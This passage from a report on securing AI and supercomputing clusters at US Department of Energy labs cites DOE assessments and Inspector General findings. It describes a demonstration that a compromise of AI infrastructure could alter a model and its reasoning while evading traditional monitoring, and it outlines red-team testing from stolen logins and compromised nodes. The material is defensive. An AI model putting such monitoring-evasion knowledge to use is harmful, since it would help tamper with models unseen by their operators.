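Most results of these attacks are not public. The Department of Energy's *Office of Cyber Assessments Program Plan* (2025) sets out the current independent testing programme. The department's *Office of Cyber Assessments* lists the titles of its reports, including 2023 assessments of Fermilab and of SLAC, a national laboratory in California. The titles don't show whether testers reached a supercomputer or how far they got with one valid login. The programme is evidence that the department takes testing seriously,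 but readers can't judge from it how well any of the department's clusters would do.

The DOE Office of Inspector General publishes more, though about general computing. In May 2023 it found that the department had not taken appropriate action on many weaknesses it already knew about. In August 2025 it reported that the department had dealt with some of them. The second evaluation also found the anonymous file shares mentioned earlier. A site's written access policy is unlikely to have listed those shares, so someone had to try to open them.

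Monitoring may miss a compromise of AI infrastructure. *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Garland, 2026) reports a 2026 demonstration by NVIDIA and Eclypsium, a firmware and hardware security company, that such a compromise could affect a model and its reasoning without being visible to traditional security controls.

The demonstration shows that an absence of alarms is weak evidence of safety, though it can't show how often such attacks happen, and both companies sell products that address this risk. A cluster could have detection software on every node, complete the Defense Department's activity for it, and still miss this kind of attack. In the second test, the operator should therefore also record whether the monitoring detected the tester.

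### Who should do the testing

Self-assessment has advantages because operators know their own configuration, can examine every node and can repeat a test after each change. In its model, CISA asks agencies to assess their own systems before they invest in new ones.

But the people who designed a cluster tend to test for the attacks they already had in mind, and they may want a good score. Replacing their opinions with recorded access attempts helps, because a colleague can rerun a script that tries 40,940 connections and check the result. A claim that the network pillar is at the Advanced stage is much harder to check.

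Outside testers are more likely to try something that the designers overlooked, but they have limited time. If they try 30 randomly chosen routes from a compromised node and all of them fail, they can be 95 per cent confident only that fewer than about one route in ten is open. Skilled testers do better than chance because they look for likely weaknesses, but a clean result still proves less than a successful attack. If the contract lets them attack only the login gateway, they can't discover anything about the fabric.

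Operators should therefore run regular automated tests that search for unauthenticated connections and time how long revocation takes. Outside testers should choose their own routes from a stolen login and a compromised node. They should have root on that node from the start, so that they don't spend the whole visit trying to get it.

Using an outside tester matters most for the administrator test. The employees who could run it are often the administrators themselves or report to the same manager, and an administrator who can single-handedly bypass the controls may also be able to edit the results.
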